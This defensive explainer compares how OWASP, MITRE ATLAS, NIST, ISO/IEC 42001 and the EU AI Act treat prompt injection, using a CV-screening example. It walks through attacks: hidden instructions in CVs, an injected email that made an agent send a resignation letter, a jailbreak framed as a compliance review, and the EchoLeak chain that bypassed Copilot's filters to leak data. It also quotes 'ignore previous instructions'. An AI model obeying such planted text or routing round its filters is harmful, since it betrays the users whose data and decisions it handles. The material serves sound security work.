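# How Security Frameworks Address Prompt Injection: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

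## Prompt injection and the kinds of rules written about it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that generates text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker places instructions in the model's input that make the system act against its intended use. The name dates from 2022. The harm an attack can do depends on the software around the model. An attacker can do little with a program that summarises its owner's notes, but a good deal with one that sorts strangers' job applications, or answers email and moves files.

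Five sets of rules and guidance apply to prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks it first among the risks of language-model applications. MITRE, a US research non-profit, lists it in ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers it in voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI in general and leaves particular attacks to be handled through that management process. The EU AI Act, the only law among the five, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be resilient.

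### A CV with a hidden instruction

Suppose an employer uses a CV-screening assistant to rank several hundred applications for one post. A software vendor developed the assistant and sells it under its own name, but the assistant sends each request to another company's language model. One applicant adds a line to a CV in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to rank this candidate first. A recruiter who opens the file doesn't see the line, but the program that extracts text from the PDF picks it up.

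The EU AI Act calls the vendor the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. The model supplier provides the vendor's underlying model, and the applicant is the attacker. The Act counts recruitment among its high-risk uses, which carry its strictest duties short of a ban. The attack could harm the other applicants, who have no dealings with the vendor and will probably never learn why they were ranked lower.

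Real applicants do this. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) described one who uploaded a CV with hidden text to a job board. By his own account, he received five interview invitations within days, but at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. Another applicant got the idea from TikTok. A British recruiter told the newspaper that some managers admire the trick and others think it deceitful.

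*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only lists of skills or invented experience meant to match keywords or raise a score. Explicit commands like the one in the example therefore appeared in fewer than about one CV in a thousand. The study counted only concealed text, so it would have missed any instruction in plain view.

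Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* says the researchers deliberately did not test whether the hidden text changed hiring outcomes, so the figures don't show that it helps applicants. The researchers also acknowledged that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what it contained.

### One sequence of text

Before the model can rank anyone, the assistant combines the vendor's instructions (score this CV against these requirements), the employer's job description and the text of the CV into a prompt. The software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often fragments of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation. David C, a technical director of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may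 be worse)* in December 2025 that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers of chat models use role tags to label each stretch of text as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. They then train the model to give the operator's text priority over the rest. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and no separate mechanism enforces them, so whether the model respects them depends on what it has learned.

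Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role tags matter inside a model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the same passages a 2% probability of being user text.

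So the style of a passage outweighed its label. That result came from one conversation about gardening, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Text written like a user's registered mostly as user text, even under a tag for tool output. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, files or code, as well as producing text. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. If a line in a CV sounds like an order from the recruiter, a model can therefore give it some of the recruiter's authority, whatever tag the vendor puts around it.

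Marking text with delimiters, role labels and written warnings is still useful engineering practice, but it is not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). The survey describes the research goal as a model that can use information from an untrusted document without letting the document change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools.

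### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. For example, a visitor to a furniture shop's website tells the delivery chatbot to forget about deliveries and write a limerick about wardrobes, and the chatbot writes one.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, web page, email or tool output that the system later reads, so the attacker needs no access to the system itself. For example, a recipe page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a joke about penguins, and a reader who asks for a summary gets the joke. The white line in the CV is an attack of this kind. *ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a benchmark for attacks on CV screening, notes that hiring is unusual because the attacker controls an entire document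 but a human may inspect it. The applicant therefore has a reason to hide the instructions.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training or filters should withhold. For example, a user might get a chatbot that refuses to swear to produce a mild oath by asking for a pirate's monologue. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which target restricted content, from CV injection, which targets a decision. A successful attack on the CV assistant produces a polite, well-formed but wrong ranking, so a filter for harmful content would find nothing to block. However, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the OWASP list.

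An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model makes a mistake. The term comes from work on classifiers, where changing a photograph's pixels too faintly for a person to notice can lead an image classifier to label a cat as a dog. The altered pixels exploit the way the classifier separates categories and contain no instruction. Security guidance tends to treat adversarial examples separately from prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mentions prompt injection and jailbreaks together and adversarial examples separately. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* likewise has separate entries for prompt injection and evasion, meaning inputs that bypass a model's decision.

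The CV case does not fit neatly into this division. It uses an instruction, as prompt injection does, but it produces a mistaken assessment, which is the usual aim of an adversarial example. The hidden skill lists are even harder to classify because they contain no instruction, yet Zhang and colleagues count them as prompt injection. The label matters legally because the EU AI Act names adversarial examples but not prompt injection.

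### A flaw to limit rather than patch

Security engineers new to prompt injection often compare it with SQL injection, which they know how to fix. Early web applications pasted visitors' input straight into queries written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could close the data field early and add a command. The remedy was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's values separately, so the database engine never interprets those values as commands.

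David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that an equivalent remedy exists. A parameterised query works by enforcing the separation a database already makes between commands and values, but a language model makes no such separation. Detecting suspicious text, training the model to favour its operator's instructions and marking which part of the input is data are all attempts to impose that separation on a technology that lacks it. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is less effective still, because an attacker can reword the request endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

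He instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy", an old security term for a program with privileges that someone without them tricks it into using. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model inherently confusable. He therefore recommends reducing both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and managing what remains as residual risk. Where an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also argues for urgency by pointing to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches passed before better defaults took hold.

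OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks after the NCSC post, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to search for weaknesses, and in one demonstration it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The admission is more persuasive because OpenAI has a commercial reason to say otherwise.

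In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers in its August 2026 list to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go.

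A remedy may still be possible, because David C's argument concerns current models and researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into new ones. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post on Red Hat's engineering blog, describes a technique called ASIDE that applies a fixed rotation to the numerical representation of every token that the application, rather than the model, has marked as data. The rotation gives the model a structural signal of which text is data, so ASIDE comes closer to a parameterised query than any label does. It requires extra training, and Red Hat calls it promising but not yet perfect and says that no foolproof protection exists.

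For an agent with tools, limiting the damage means taking away its power to send email or delete files. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. This advice is hard to apply to the CV assistant because the applicant wants only a better ranking, and producing rankings is the assistant's whole job, so there is no spare power to remove. The vendor can still compare the text extracted from a PDF with the page as a person would see it, as one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors does, though this will miss an instruction left in plain view. A recruiter can also read the CVs behind the ranking, but one who reads only the top ten may catch the cheating applicant and still never see the candidate who was pushed down to eleventh.

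### Six kinds of document

An awareness list names the most serious risks in a field, usually ranked, and suggests remedies. OWASP (2026) offers its Top 10 for LLM Applications to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. The list has no legal force, but Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. The employer in the example could also write the list into its contract with the vendor, who would then owe the employer compliance.

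MITRE ATLAS is a threat knowledge base that sorts what attackers do into tactics (their aims) and techniques (their means). Security teams can use it to plan tests and describe incidents in a common vocabulary, but it sets no requirements. A voluntary framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, guides organisations in finding, measuring and treating risks. Organisations may adopt all or part of the NIST framework, and NIST does not certify those that do.

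A certifiable management standard goes further by setting requirements that an outside auditor can check. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers the organisation's management system, including its policies, assignment of responsibilities and risk assessments. The vendor could hold a valid certificate even if its assistant followed instructions hidden in CVs, because the certificate covers the organisation's processes, not the product's resistance to attack.

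The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine those who break it. Its requirements for high-risk systems are general, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that its system complies.

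OWASP and MITRE name prompt injection, but their guidance is not legally binding. The EU AI Act is binding on both the vendor and the employer, though it does not use the term.

| Document | Issuer | Legal force | Addressee | Names prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) | OWASP, a non-profit foundation | None | Developers, architects, security teams and their managers | Yes, as the first entry |
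| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit | None | Security analysts, testers and defenders | Yes, as a technique |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and its Generative AI Profile (2024) | NIST, a US government agency | None; voluntary | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Framework: no. Profile: yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies | None of its own; certification available | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems | No |
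| EU AI Act (2024) | European Parliament and Council | Binding, with fines | Providers, deployers and others in the supply chain | No |
| Harmonised standards under the Act | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; presumption of conformity after citation in the Official Journal | Chiefly providers of high-risk systems | Depends on the standard |

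## OWASP: contain the damage through application design

OWASP expects some prompt injections to succeed. In the 2026 Top 10, the leaders of its language-model project tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti. OWASP instead advises developers to build the surrounding application so that nothing important breaks when an attacker fools the model.

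Practitioners now regard prompt injection as unavoidable, according to Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list. He told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that three years earlier the community around the list had wrongly assumed it was comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care. Model developers keep improving their models' resistance, but he thinks attackers are improving faster.

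### Why assume that the attack succeeds

Most corporate teams try to keep the attack out. According to O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, they sanitise incoming text, run classifiers over it, and write elaborate system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that tell it to ignore conflicting orders. The article calls this good work that should continue, but notes that all these techniques depend on the model not falling for the attack.

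Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that each mitigation lowers an attack's chance of success but doesn't reduce it to zero. Repeated attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. If a filter stops 99 in 100 attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, argued to ReversingLabs that a developer can make permissions deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. If the assistant's credential only allows it to read files, no wording in a CV will enable it to delete one. The same restriction limits the damage from an ambiguous request or the model's own mistake, which a better injection filter would not do.

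Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with OWASP in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps and policy engines. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates new behaviour on every run, so nobody can review it in advance as they would ordinary code. He would give AI systems enough freedom to find and repair their own faults, and concentrate on detecting failures quickly. His objection is stronger against approval steps than against permissions, since a read-only credential works even if nobody predicts what the agent will attempt. Quick detection also comes too late for some harms, because a company cannot get a confidential file back once its agent has sent it to a stranger.

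### The prompt injection entry

Prompt injection is LLM01 in OWASP's 2026 list. According to Respan, OWASP defines it as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The input need not contain an instruction or come from a hostile author, so the hidden skill lists that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs would count if they raised a score in a way the vendor did not intend.

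The input can be text, an image, audio or video, and it does not have to be human-readable. It can also come from a tool's output, the model's own intermediate reasoning or its stored memory. OWASP also counts an injection as direct when it comes from someone else who has the user's access.

Respan reports that three features of an application make an injection more dangerous. The first is the missing separation between instructions and data, which OWASP calls "context-window pooling". If a CV assistant reads fifty applications in one request, a line in one of them can affect how the model scores the others. The second is persistent memory, which lets an injection outlast the session in which it arrived. An instruction saved in March could still affect rankings in June. The third is "agentic execution", which turns manipulated output into an action on a real system.

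In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker with few privileges writes text in a channel that an organisation trusts, such as a feedback form or a support ticket. An employee's assistant later reads the text and acts on it with the employee's credentials, copying source code or extracting a database that the attacker could not have reached directly. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes this scenario as an example of agentic execution and notes that OWASP added a good deal about agents to the entry this year.

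The whole document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to the penetration-testing company Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The new material in the prompt injection entry also covers cross-modal attacks, which hide instructions in images or sound. A job applicant could, for example, hide instructions in the photograph on a CV. OWASP added new attacks to existing entries because, as Respan reports, extra categories would have fragmented the list for little benefit. It also moved its references to other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and NIST's guidance, into a single appendix that records which version of each framework it used.

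OWASP's layered remedies for LLM01 include filters and detectors that reduce the number of successful attacks, and other controls that limit what a successful attack can do. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading on a Taiwanese developers' forum, highlights two of the controls that limit damage: least privilege (giving software only the access its task requires) and human approval for high-risk actions. Citadelo adds that OWASP still includes input sanitisation but now gives it lower priority.

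Eric also describes a diagram that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into the system on the outside, mechanisms that magnify an attack in the middle and the resulting harms at the centre. An attack moves inwards through the rings. The defender starts at the centre by deciding which harm the organisation cannot tolerate, then works outwards to decide what each ring must block. For the CV assistant, that harm might be an automatic rejection that no person reviews. A vendor that starts from that harm will design a different product from one that starts with a list of suspicious phrases.

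### One attack under several headings

Excessive Agency, or LLM03, is the entry about what a fooled model can do. It covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model misbehave. OWASP traces the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Citadelo illustrates all three with a tool that summarises email:

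- The tool needs only to read messages, so an ability to send them is excess functionality.
- If it can send as any user, and not only the person who asked for the summary, it has excess permissions.
- If it sends without asking that person to confirm, it has excess autonomy.

OWASP recommends fewer tools, with narrower functions, running under the user's identity. It advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command or fetches any web address. Respan adds that the application's trusted code should hold the credentials, and that privileged requests should pass through a policy engine, a program with fixed rules that checks each request just before it takes effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson gives much the same advice, including read-only tools and human approval for anything hard to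 reverse. Constantin points out that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, though little of this advice requires buying a new product.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal. The older list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and take actions with downstream consequences. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two, so OWASP advises developers to read both lists.

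OpenAI's demonstration with the resignation letter falls under three OWASP entries. The planted email was a prompt injection (LLM01). The agent could send a letter to the chief executive without checking with the user, which is excessive agency (LLM03). It also abandoned the out-of-office reply for the attacker's purpose, which is goal hijack (ASI01). A developer working on LLM01 would make the agent less likely to obey the email, while one working on LLM03 would make it ask before sending. Under ASI01, the developer would also consider whether the agent is still pursuing the task its user set.

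Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* proposes deciding which list applies to a component by asking whether it can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to. A CV assistant that only returns scores belongs mainly under the older list. If the vendor adds a feature that emails rejections to low scorers and books interviews for the rest, the agentic list applies too.

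### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 contained enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not count towards the ranking.

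The community vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn it. The incident record still had enough weight to move an entry by a tier when the two sources were far apart. They differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record.

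| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Vote: first. Incidents: outside the top ten |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Agreement that it belongs higher |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Vote: near the bottom. Incidents: near the top |

Prompt injection's first place mostly reflects how worried practitioners are, and a weighted average of ranks would not have produced it. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident record, the best position outside the top ten. Its weighted rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. An entry that came second on both measures, as sensitive information disclosure may have done, would score 2 and rank higher. OWASP must therefore have combined the sources in some other way, perhaps by using vote totals, so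 that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low rank in the incident record.

### Why so few recorded incidents?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Teams work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and reads the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

This may well be true of companies with large security teams, but other evidence counts against it. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that category ranks high in the incident record. Wilson believes attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, defences are unlikely to be strong enough to push the risk out of the top ten. Invicti itself says there is little defence against instructions hidden in images, audio and video, so defences cannot explain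 a shortage of incidents of that kind.

Under-reporting is at least as likely an explanation. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software products, and their coverage of those flaws is incomplete. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years*, made this point about an article that had used such data to announce a surge in SQL injection. CVE, the catalogue behind the figures, is not guaranteed to include every publicly disclosed flaw. A successful injection may also leave no trace to report. Zhang and colleagues' 1% amounts to roughly 2,000 CVs with hidden injections at a single recruitment-software company, equal to nearly a third of the incidents OWASP classified across all categories. The comparison is loose, since most of those CVs contained no instruction. Still, an employer whose assistant obeyed a hidden instruction would probably never know, and would have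 little reason to file a vulnerability report if it did.

The classifiers may also have filed injections under other headings. People who report an incident tend to describe the harm, such as stolen data or a deleted file, and may not know that a sentence in a document caused it. A classifier reading such a report could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If that happened often, the record would undercount prompt injection and overcount the entries that describe its effects.

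Practitioners may overestimate the risk. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused harm. Mend.io argues that security staff think mainly about attackers, although the costliest failures on record involve a model that made a mistake without an attacker. The published figures don't establish that claim about cost, because they only count incidents. But the gap between the vote and the incident data on misinformation does suggest that voters give too little weight to failures without an attacker, so they could also be giving too much weight to prompt injection.

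An incident count cannot show which explanation is right, because that would take records of blocked as well as successful attempts, from applications with strong and weak defences. The uncertainty matters for a company deciding how much to spend on injection filters, but less for one deciding whether to restrict permissions. Those restrictions also address excessive agency, which ranks third with support from both sources.

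### From a list of risks to requirements

The ten entries do not define what would count as a pass. According to an unsigned reference page titled *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, they describe risks, and an organisation cannot derive a test plan directly from them. OWASP has other documents for test planning, but they vary in how much a tester can check.

OWASP's most exact standard is the Application Security Verification Standard. Version 5.0.0, published in May 2025, has about 350 requirements in 17 chapters. It covers software in general, but its most useful requirements for a language-model application concern output. If a CV assistant writes a summary that a recruiter reads in a browser, the application must encode the text so that the browser displays it and never runs it as code. A tester can check this by planting a harmless script in a CV and looking at the page. OWASP is applying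 the same approach to AI systems in a separate project, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS).

The AI Testing Guide provides methods and checklists for testing an AI system's security, reliability, fairness and privacy. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide covers simulated attacks in four phases: the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour in operation. Both guides explain how to look for prompt injection, which is a separate problem from how much resistance a test can establish.

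According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP introduced a maturity framework for agents in June 2026 to help organisations bring their governance up to the level their systems require. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard extends its guidance towards practical enforcement while agents run, which is when containment most needs precise rules.

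Respan recommends that, before testing begins, testers match each risk to the feature that exposes the application to it. They should also report anything they didn't reach as untested, so that nobody assumes a clean result covers it. They should record the OWASP edition they used, because some identifiers now refer to different risks. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption, or uncontrolled use of computing resources, in 2026.

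### What OWASP's advice means for the CV assistant

The first step in Citadelo's checklist is to find every place where untrusted content can reach the model and consider what would happen if that content held malicious instructions. For the employer, the untrusted content is the CV, the covering letter, any photograph and any portfolio the assistant opens through a link. At worst, malicious instructions there could cause a qualified applicant to receive a rejection that no one at the company chose to send.

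Under least privilege, the assistant would then have only the access and functions the ranking task needs. It should read only the applications for the relevant post, using the account of the recruiter who asked, and should not open arbitrary links. If it can send rejections, a recruiter should confirm them first. The employer can choose some of these settings, but others depend on how the vendor built the product. OWASP wrote its list mainly for people who build and secure applications, so an employer that buys an application has to turn much of the advice into questions for the vendor.

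If the assistant scores each CV in a separate request and keeps no memory between them, the white line can raise its author's score but cannot make the model mark down the other candidates. The attack still pushes some honest candidates down a place, but it can no longer reorder the whole ranking.

Hidden prompts offer less protection. The vendor may have told the model to ignore any instructions in a CV, but OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover such hidden context. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, reports that developers should not rely on hidden context as the sole control over authorisation or policy. An applicant who learned the vendor's scoring rules could also tailor an injection to them.

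These measures don't protect the score itself, because permission settings can't distinguish a deserved high score from an undeserved one. OWASP's entry on misinformation is more useful here than the one on excessive agency. It covers misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a human decision, and one of its remedies is to separate producing a claim from acting on it, with a check in between. The vendor could require the assistant to quote the passage that supports each score and have ordinary software confirm that the passage appears on the visible page. This check would catch a score based on white text but not one based on a visible lie, which might also deceive a human reader.

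Human approval needs similar care, because a recruiter who only confirms the top ten will unknowingly approve a ranking the attacker has manipulated. The employer should also have someone read a sample of the CVs ranked below those ten.

OWASP cannot make either company do any of this, and following the list earns no certificate. A vendor that advertises "OWASP compliance" is describing its own interpretation of a list of risks. An employer that wants something enforceable would do better to name the 2026 edition in the contract and specify the controls it expects, such as separate scoring and confirmation before rejection. It should also check that it has the right edition, because Eric found that OWASP's main Top 10 page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August 2026, more than a week after the new list appeared.

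## MITRE ATLAS: catalogue what attackers do

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) starts from the attacker, whereas OWASP's list starts from an application and the ways it can fail. Its premise is that defenders should study what attackers have done, step by step, and plan their defences around those steps.

In February, MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. It matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS entries, drew the path of each attack and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks, even if their wording is new.

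### Tactics, techniques and maturity labels

ATLAS is structured like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In the July 2026 release, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics, or attackers' aims, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which means gaining a way to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by practising on a copy.

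Each tactic has techniques, and some techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE links them to mitigations and explains in a sentence or two how each mitigation might help. The case studies divide an attack into ordered steps and label each step with a technique and a tactic. MITRE marks every case study as an incident or an exercise by researchers.

Techniques also carry a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in autumn 2025:

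- **Feasible** means that researchers have shown the technique working in a research setting. MITRE gives this label to planting malicious content in a data source that an agent's tools consult.
- **Demonstrated** means that a red team (testers who play the attacker) or other researchers have made it work on a realistic system. Hiding a prompt in text the colour of the page has this label.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Destroying data through an agent's tools has this label.

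The labels describe the strength of the evidence. They don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

### The prompt injection entry

Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051 in ATLAS. MITRE defines it as an adversary crafting malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways. This is narrower than OWASP's definition, which requires neither a hostile author nor an instruction. If an applicant unknowingly used a CV template with hidden text, the incident would fall under OWASP's entry but not MITRE's.

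MITRE places the technique under Execution, the tactic that covers running malicious code, and notes that an injection often gives the attacker a foothold for later steps. The sub-techniques are Direct, Indirect and the newer Triggered injection. A Triggered injection takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's system, and it often targets agents.

The Indirect and Triggered sub-techniques are hard to tell apart. In two of MITRE's case studies, researchers emailed hidden instructions to a user, whose assistant later read the email while carrying out an ordinary request. MITRE classifies the attack on Microsoft's Copilot as Triggered and the one on ChatGPT as Indirect. Two security teams counting attacks by sub-technique could therefore get different totals from the same records.

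MITRE labels direct injection "Realized" but indirect injection only "Demonstrated". The lower label may be out of date for CV screening, since Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in real job applications, though few contained an instruction. An employer can't infer from "Demonstrated" that no applicant has tried it.

### Related techniques

Jailbreaking has its own entry, T0054, whereas OWASP treats it as a kind of direct injection. MITRE's definition includes altering the model's weights, which requires no prompt. An attack can still combine jailbreaking with prompt injection. In one case, Microsoft researchers placed an indirect injection in GitHub content that Anthropic's Claude Code would read. They also disguised their request for a secret key as a compliance review and had the model alter the key's format, which got around its refusal to reveal one. MITRE records that part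 as a jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026.

LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) covers hiding an injection in tiny or invisible text, an image's pixels or a file's metadata, or disguising it with an encoding. RAG Poisoning (T0070) targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. An attacker who gets a malicious document into the collection can affect answers long afterwards, so MITRE lists the technique under Persistence.

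In AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), the attacker gets an agent to use its tools. MITRE lists this technique under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, because the agent may reach data or systems that the attacker cannot.

### Mitigations for prompt injection

MITRE links seven mitigations to T0051:

- **Access control (M0019):** require users to identify themselves, and monitor their queries.
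- **Guardrails (M0020):** check prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and proposed actions.
- **Guidelines (M0021):** instruct the model to treat outside content as untrusted data.
- **Model alignment (M0022):** train the model to resist unsafe prompts.
- **Logging (M0024):** record inputs, outputs and an agent's intermediate steps.
- **Input and output validation (M0033):** check and clean the data passing between an agent's components, using software outside the agent.
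- **AI red team (M0035):** attack the system regularly under controlled conditions.

Access control does little against an applicant, because the applicant never logs in to the assistant. Logging and red teaming can reveal an injection but won't block it. The remaining four are mostly meant to keep the injection from reaching the model or help the model resist it, although guardrails can also stop an unsafe action.

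Most of the controls that OWASP puts first appear in ATLAS under T0053, the next step in the attack, rather than under prompt injection. They include least privilege (M0026 to M0028), human approval (M0029), restrictions on tools once untrusted data has entered the prompt (M0030) and separation between an agent's components (M0032). A developer who reads only the prompt injection entry would miss them.

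### New techniques for agents

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques. Zenity says they extend ATLAS beyond threats to language models. The autumn 2025 additions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include discovering how an agent is configured, stealing credentials from that configuration and sending data out through the agent's tools. MITRE also renamed T0053, previously LLM Plugin Compromise.

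Some agents block certain tools during any turn of the conversation in which they read untrusted data. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094), a technique from November 2025, evades this defence by telling the agent to wait until a later turn to act. Researchers at SafeBreach put such instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, but acted only after the user's next reply, which could be as ordinary as a thank-you. It could then operate the lights, windows and boiler in a connected home.

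In 2026 MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110), in which the tool itself is malicious. For example, an email tool might send the requested message but secretly copy it to the attacker. The model doesn't have to follow a malicious instruction for this to work, so training it to resist prompt injection wouldn't help.

### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could steal some of that information by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. Aim Labs called the vulnerability EchoLeak.

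Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past a separate safeguard at each stage:

1. The attacker sent an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request. Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions told it to put sensitive information into a web address in its answer and not to mention the email.
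3. Copilot's output filter normally removed external links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The address belonged to an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically. This removed the need for a click.
5. The software blocked images from unapproved sites. The attacker therefore routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data with it.

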